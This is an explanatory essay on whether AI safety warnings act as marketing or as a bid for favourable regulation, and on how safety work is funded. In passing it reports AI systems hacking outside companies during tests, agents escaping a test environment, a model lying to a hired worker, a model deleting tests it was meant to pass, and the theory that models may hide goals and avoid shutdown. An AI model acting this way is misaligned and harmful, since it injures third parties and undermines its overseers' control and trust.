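# Commercial motives and fear-based arguments in AI safety advocacy, and how to judge whether safety funding is justified

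## Who warns about AI, who pays for safety work, and who profits

Since the early 2010s, a growing number of researchers, executives and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many of them earn their living from AI or from working to make it safe. The best-known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

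Critics argue that warnings about AI help sell products, bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, or raise money for safety organisations. Defenders answer that the people giving these warnings held their views before they could profit from them, or that safety work is part of building AI that does what its buyers want. Legislators have to decide whose advice to take, and donors have to decide whether safety work deserves their money.

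### Four terms

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. As part of this work, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs of its models in July 2026 and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the episode among other incidents.

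Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model deletes the tests. The model may have been able to fix the program, but it didn't do what the programmer intended. News reports often use the word more broadly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) uses it to include adherence to human values and ethics, which can conflict with a user's wishes when the user wants something harmful.

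Capability means what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Google's Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords during a test of its hacking skills. The same capability could be useful to a security team or a thief.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that someone used AI to design would cause an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone, but killing ten million people would be horrific without being existential, since the survivors could rebuild. The break-ins of 2026 caused neither kind of harm, and people disagree about how much can be inferred from them about existential risk.

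### The dispute from 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and in 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of large models. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic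 of using fear to win favourable regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked the startup Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on slowing down. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Amodei called for an industry slowdown, and Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei postponed the training of its next model.

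### Who speaks, and what each gains or loses

Company executives have the most to gain and to lose. A chief executive who describes a product as powerful enough to be dangerous may impress investors and get a hearing from legislators, but may also end up with rules that slow the company down, or with a promise to keep. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when he announced the six-week postponement. He also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Yet Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of safety, particularly for a stock whose valuation had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day to about $1.3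 trillion, but it does show that a company can announce a safety measure without its share price falling that day.

Competition pulls executives the other way. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that on 7 and 8 October, Anthropic released a cheaper Claude, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. These launches do not strictly contradict the call, which concerned the pace of capability at the frontier, but they do not look much like restraint either.

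Employees profit from the company's growth through their pay and shares, and they risk their jobs if they speak against it, though how much they risk depends on what they do. Signatories of the July 2026 letter asked the US government for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on publication, and 1,324 later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff could sign it without much fear for their jobs. Coxon, by contrast, gave up a position to accuse AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

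Some employees have also pledged part of their gains to charity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a special class of Anthropic voting share that the company allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock staff have pledged. Those employees don't keep the value of that stock, but a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about.

Grant-funded organisations and academics do not sell AI, but their income depends to varying degrees on donors who believe the danger is serious. A group that concluded the danger was small would weaken its case for its next grant. University researchers with permanent posts are less exposed to this pressure because their salaries do not depend on their conclusions, but they also compete for project money. However, people on grants can criticise AI companies more freely than employees can. In November 2026, days before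 Anthropic's market debut, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Critics have interests of their own. Aidan Gomez argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He runs Cohere, a smaller AI company that would be subject to those rules. Sacks and Trump, who oppose a slowdown, are part of an administration that wants to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, who has argued that AI companies will pace themselves safely without new rules, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to those companies.

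Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's share-sale filing plays it down. He also advises on grants for AI safety projects. People on every side have interests, so a person's interest is a reason to check what they say, not to reject it.

### Where safety money comes from

AI companies do much of the safety work themselves and publish little about what it costs. The most informative figures so far come from Anthropic, which began releasing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. In a sample week in July, safety took up about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that these figures err on the low side because Anthropic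 counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of spending, because some safety research relies more on people than on machines, a limit that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) attributes to Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the 6% to 12% range as a share of the company's computing resources. That description is too broad, because the 6% is a share of research computing and leaves out the machines that serve customers.

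Philanthropic spending is easier to add up. The best current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform for public grantmaking and is one of the funders on the list. Many of the list's figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1bn | All catastrophic risks; $324m of the 2025 figure came from its AI fund |
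| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", including defence against biological and cyber attacks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | AI alone |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its causes, animal welfare among them |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | AI alone |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI |
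| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Mostly AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | AI alone |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | AI safety research alone |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly AI; some biosecurity |
| **Sum** | **about $566m** | **about $1.85bn** | |

These sums are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Its public records for the year so far list $240.6 million from its AI fund and $46.3 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. If the full $1 billion were split in the same proportion, about $840 million would go to AI, and the expected total for all funders would fall to roughly $1.7 billion. But the records omit some very large AI grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, so AI's true share may be higher.

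The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. In June 2026 the foundation spoke of finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Some money also appears twice. For example, Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

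The funding is clearly concentrated among a few donors. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying the other $34million. A safety organisation that loses these donors' confidence has few other sources of funding.

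Funders differ in how they handle financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity businesses, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grants might affect. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large part of OpenAI and grows richer as the company does.

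Government money is the hardest of the three to separate out. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropists, so it is only partly public. In the United States, the federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on controlling and understanding AI. Both programmes pay outside researchers, so these figures exclude what the governments spend on their own testing staff. Companies also support outside work directly. In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

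Philanthropists expect to give about $1 to safety for every $400 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company forecasts and puts the four companies' capital spending in 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Most of the money goes to chips and data centres. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same forecasts for two of the four, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft.

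The ratio leaves out the companies' own safety work. It also cannot show that safety is underfunded, because a laboratory for studying models costs far less than the machines that run them for a billion users. But it is evidence against the idea that safety is where the big money in AI is. For an individual researcher, the relevant comparison is between a safety salary and what their next best job would pay.

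### Sincerity, truth and value for money

People who argue about motives often treat three questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the claim is true, and whether the money that follows is well spent. An accident at Meta in 2026 shows how the answers can differ. Irregular, a startup that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, gets more business when AI companies worry more about those skills. In August, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during one of Irregular's tests had given Meta's Muse model access to the internet, and that the model had hacked another company.

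The incident confirms that a model under test can attack outsiders, but it doesn't show whether Irregular's founders believe their own warnings. Meta paid for a safety test that resulted in a break-in, which is poor value even allowing for what the engineers learned. A single botched test is no argument against testing in general, and a better-run one might have exposed the same skill without a victim.

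Each question also needs its own evidence. What speakers gave up, and what they said before they had anything to gain, are evidence of whether they are sincere. Judging whether a claim is true requires experiments with models and sound reasoning from those experiments to larger dangers. The value of a grant depends on what would have happened without it. A donor who can inspect the research may never need to judge the researcher's sincerity, but a legislator who hears from an executive about an unreleased model that no outsider has tested can rely on little besides the executive's sincerity.

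## The case that warnings of danger are a sales pitch

The more careful critics of AI warnings do not accuse anyone of lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts the good faith of the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon and of Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. But he objects to the effect of such statements. Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that it could be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not anyone intended it. If that is right, an honest warning may sell a product as well as a calculated one, so proof of sincerity does not answer the criticism.

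Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that, in the definition Seymour quotes, "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a seller's inflated account of what a technology can do and object only to the consequences, and they can do this even if they have no financial interest of their own.

In 2024, for example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites), went to the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit, hired a person to solve it and lied about having poor eyesight. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told the model to hire someone on Taskrabbit. They gave it an account, a false name and a credit card,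 dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it halfway through what it was doing. The model did come up with the lie itself, so the story was partly true, but Harari credited GPT-4 with a plan that people had supplied. His version closely matches the one OpenAI published in the document that accompanied the model, so a critic with no AI to sell had passed on a company's flattering account of its product.

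### How a warning could sell

Critics argue that calling AI dangerous helps sell it, because the danger implies that it is powerful. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) write that claiming AI is this dangerous "implicitly certifies" its power and market value. They argue that protesters also help the industry whenever they treat "AI" as one autonomous force, because companies describe it the same way.

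Other dangerous industries have not advertised their dangers. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI may differ because some of its dangers are also its selling points. A reactor that is more likely to melt down does not produce more electricity, but a security team would pay for a model that is good at breaking into computers. However, a danger implies a valuable product only when it comes from the model's skill. A model that deletes the tests it was meant to pass is dangerous because it is hard to control, and no customer wants that. A company that warns about loss of control is therefore both advertising a strength and admitting a defect, and critics seldom separate the two.

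The argument also requires that power attract money. Serazio describes AI as extremely expensive, with a speculative business model, and says its makers need investors to believe they are paying for something extraordinary. Mint's *AI doomsaying* adds that the companies have too few examples of quick returns to show the public before their share sales, and that stories of AI agents conspiring to attack another firm get more attention than good news. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes the same two claims about the press and investors.

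A warning might also win trust. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers persuade educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit the weaknesses of their case. An executive who volunteers that a product is dangerous sounds more believable on everything else. The warning also gives recruits a reason to join. Seymour summarises the reasoning: the risk becomes the justification, because if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

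The claim that warnings of danger are a sales pitch is least convincing when the supposed audience is customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and names entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency among their themes. If fear sold AI to ordinary people, companies would probably use it in their advertisements. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, and talk of extinction is unlikely to make it more popular. The claim is more plausible if the audience is investors and governments, but even then critics mostly infer the pitch's success from incentives and offer little evidence that any particular warning raised money.

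Hype normally fades when results disappoint, which is a difficulty for the critics. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how it could last. Ordinary hype promises something soon and creates a fear of missing out, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check that promise now, so money and attention keep coming. Uncertainty about what artificial general intelligence is, when it will arrive and whether it will be safe leaves room for stories that appeal to different investors, so it does not put them off.

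This theoretical paper draws on statements and documents from the industry, and it does not measure how much money any of those statements brought in. Its point about dates is also outdated. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade, and Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A decade without extinction would not disprove a 10% forecast, but such forecasts rest on nearer-term claims about what models can do, which researchers can test today.

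Finally, critics argue that warnings of future danger distract from the harm AI already causes. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI with tobacco. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and in a court case in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to harm that has not happened yet, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument to the BBC. She said the warnings are part of a pattern of unsubstantiated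 claims of power and distract from environmental damage and exploited labour.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they secretly agreed on it. Kayser-Bril takes it as a sign of bad faith that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter stopped developing new models. That proves little, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors without slowing them. The tobacco comparison is weaker still, because cigarette makers wanted doubt in order to delay regulation, whereas a company that says its product might kill everyone gives legislators a reason to act.

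### Does the pitch make the danger false?

A warning that works as advertising can still be true, so critics who think the danger is unreal need a separate argument. Seymour offers one in a Jacobin essay, aimed at the claim that AI systems could have goals of their own. According to a theory developed since Bostrom, training may leave a system with a goal nobody intended, which would give it reason to hide that goal, avoid shutdown and gather resources. Seymour objects that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life. Researchers may say it has goals because this predicts its behaviour, but Seymour argues that a pattern people observe in a model's output cannot act as a cause and generate further goals, such as self-preservation. On this view, criti-hype depends on treating the observed pattern as an inner cause.

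The objection is weaker than it looks. A heat-seeking missile has no inner life either, but it can still kill the pilot it is following. Seymour concedes that describing models as having goals predicts their behavior well in the circumstances researchers have tested. The dispute is over whether it will still do so when more capable models have opportunities that no test gave them. OpenAI's agents had such an opportunity when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and their lack of an inner life did not prevent the break-in. However, the break-in did not show that any of the agents had a lasting aim of its own, and the argument about extinction needs something like that.

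### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, lists the misuses that led the company to withhold the full GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, helped write it.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was more modest than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right, called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It did not say that GPT-2 threatened humanity. On familiar topics the model wrote reasonable text about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for a job, and did the same when it released the full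 model nine months later, which fits the critics' point about recruits.

A day later, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the news. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the decision catapulted OpenAI into the public eye.

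OpenAI then released the model in steps. It published a version 8% of the full size in February, one about a quarter of the size in May, and one half the size in August. It said then that misuse of the half-size version, or a worrying finding from one of its research partners, could still change its plans for the rest of the release. Neither changed those plans, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

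By then, the partners had tested some of the original fears. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size one 6.72, which suggested releasing the full version would add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda, and produced examples for four ideologies. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat.

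It seems more likely that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous than that the delay had worked. By August several people had reproduced the model, including Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, who made an open-source version. Spammers therefore had an alternative before OpenAI released its own model, but apparently made little use of it. Cohen also argued that the delay slowed work on defences, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text.

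Some researchers still saw value in the staged release. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought it was of little use for a model others could copy so easily, but a helpful precedent for later models. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned the publicity around it.

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled the GPT-2 episode as one where "wild-eyed technologists" made some very confident claims. Clark concluded that people can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison (2024) quotes this lesson in *GPT-2 five years later* and adds that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20 by 2024. The critics were right about GPT-2 itself, but their case was weaker if they meant that machine-written text would never be a problem. OpenAI had said in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as the output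 became more reliable.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Critics cited GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find flaws in many programs, operating systems and browsers, including "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. It gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

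The Straits Times called the evidence unsettling but said the presentation, which included a slick video, resembled that of GPT-2, whose eventual release had only made people more curious about OpenAI. Anthropic was also preparing its share sale. Restricting access can also be marketing, since a product that only Apple, Amazon and a few others may use sounds worth having.

Outsiders soon had more evidence to judge by than they did in 2019. In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them. The review therefore supports the claim that Mythos made attacks easier, but gives less support to the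 claim in the announcement that got the most attention, that Mythos was skilled at discovering unknown bugs.

With a lead of seven months, Mythos would be matched by about November if rivals kept to the trend. Withholding it could therefore give defenders only a short head start. Anthropic waited only two months before it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Critics can fairly say that the danger did not keep Anthropic from the market for long, though Anthropic's supporters can answer that the restriction was meant to allow time for repairs and safeguards. The timing fits both accounts, but the comparison with GPT-2 fails on the main point, because outside evidence supports much of what Anthropic said about the danger, whether or not the announcement was advertising.

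### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The fullest examination of the claim about attention is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the publisher of the 2023 pause letter, so they are not neutral, but they set the argument out more precisely than its supporters usually do:

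1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.
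3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does, since its success attracted investors and then made people worry about where the investment would lead. Their argument rebuts the claim that fear started the boom, but it is weaker against Serazio, who claims only that fear adds to the appeal. Nobody has measured the effect of fear separately from that of ChatGPT's success.

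They also reply that more investment could pay for work on present harms. It could, but this doesn't address the complaint in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerated claims encourage people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready, and to believe its wrong answers. If so, hype causes present harm directly, even when it distracts nobody.

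The reply about causes succeeds when applied to the dominance of executives, because rich companies get a hearing on any subject. Tobacco and energy executives got a hearing while playing danger down. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. This point is weaker, because signing a statement doesn't give a professor a say in drafting a law.

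Their reply on how companies frame the discussion is the weakest. They see limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks, and cite Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's apology in 2024 for biased images from Gemini. They add that whistleblowers accused OpenAI that year of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product, or hide its own lapses, and still prefer to talk in public about distant dangers. Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, and Amodei does so now. A better reply today is that executives' warnings have moved towards lost jobs and cyberattacks, as The Straits Times observes. Companies and their critics are therefore no longer divided over future and present risks as neatly as the argument assumes.

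Recent events in American politics support Swoboda and colleagues' view of legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. If talk of extinction had dominated these politicians' thinking, they would probably not have made these choices.

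Critics have more evidence from Europe. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warning changed anyone's mind about the law.

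The Act's rules on "emotion AI", software that its sellers say can read people's feelings, developed in the opposite direction. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes early drafts that concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, a fear based on exaggerated ideas of what the software can do. Campaigners then turned the Act towards the harm the software actually does. The example shows that a speculative worry can misdirect a law, and that determined campaigners can correct it.

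Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity, so concern about extinction can increase concern about other risks. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which used internet searches and the funding of ethics organisations to measure interest in AI ethics and found that it had held steady or grown. They grant that there are some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

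The reply refutes the strong claim that concern about extinction has crowded out everything else, but it cannot rule out a smaller distraction. The critics' claim is about how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings about extinction, and the search and funding data measure only how much they did receive. Experiments that show the warnings to some people and not to others can test this more directly.

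## The case that warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

Cigarette makers wanted to avoid regulation, but some industries benefit from it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares and for 40 years did not approve a single new major carrier. This protected the established airlines from new competitors.

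The economist George Stigler proposed a general theory of this in 1971. He wrote that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry, but that as a rule the industry acquires it and is its main beneficiary (passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulated industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Stigler's article never used the phrase, according to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

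Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket lists it first among the article's five main weaknesses, and the economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version of the claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. A law on AI could likewise favour Anthropic and still be worth having.

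Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described how such rules win public support. Dwight Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story, in which Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Bootleggers, who sold illegal moonshine, liked the bans because they stopped legal sales for a day. The Baptists' moral case persuaded legislators, few of whom would have been swayed by the bootleggers' profits. Yandle's list of what industry and labour want from regulators, given in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), starts with protection from competition and from technological change.

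The Baptists in this story are sincere, so the sincerity of safety advocates doesn't rebut the charge of capture, just as it doesn't rebut the charge of advertising. The comparison fits AI companies less well. Bootleggers were already breaking the law and lost nothing when it got stricter, but an AI company that campaigns for safety rules will have to obey them, so it gains an advantage only if the rules cost its rivals more.

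### The charge against AI companies

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's story to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source software. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

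On 14 October 2025, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) explains that Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

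Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. He added that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could help the whole industry.

In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge, and Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that regulation need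 not end competition, but it is weak evidence of how many AI companies would survive, because a restaurant is much cheaper to open than an AI laboratory.

By September Sacks was arguing instead that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) prints the post and agrees with it.

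Willingness to slow down alone is a poor test of motive, because even a sincere company may refuse. Amodei has nonetheless done part of what Sacks asked by postponing the next model's training. He announced the delay alongside five principles for legislation, so critics can still say that his aim was regulation.

### Who can afford the rules

Capture would work through compliance costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $2 million a year in lawyers, tests and audits. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend only 0.02%. The smaller company might have to lay off staff or shut down.

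Now suppose the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million. The small company pays nothing, and a company just above that threshold pays 0.4% of its revenue. The law gives small companies a slight advantage over large ones. The same $2 million cost can therefore protect the largest companies or burden them, depending on which companies the law covers.

Rules can still burden small companies that are exempt from them. A startup that grows will eventually outgrow the exemption, and if the law requires official approval before release, the delay may hurt a startup with six months' cash far more than a company with billions in the bank. Rules can also affect small companies through their suppliers. But for companies building frontier AI, compliance is a minor obstacle compared with computing power. A $2 million compliance bill would add 2% to the cost of training a $100 million model.

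### Whom the laws and proposals cover

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. A company that further trained someone else's model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on that training. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down, and from 2026 they would have needed a yearly independent audit. Staff of a California Assembly committee wrote that these requirements were "not onerous".

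OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz, although these companies should have welcomed the bill if it was meant to protect them. Anthropic asked for changes that softened enforcement, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a newer AI company, xAI, supported it. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). The bill therefore had supporters with moral motives, whom Yandle calls Baptists, but very few bootleggers, his term for supporters who stand to profit.

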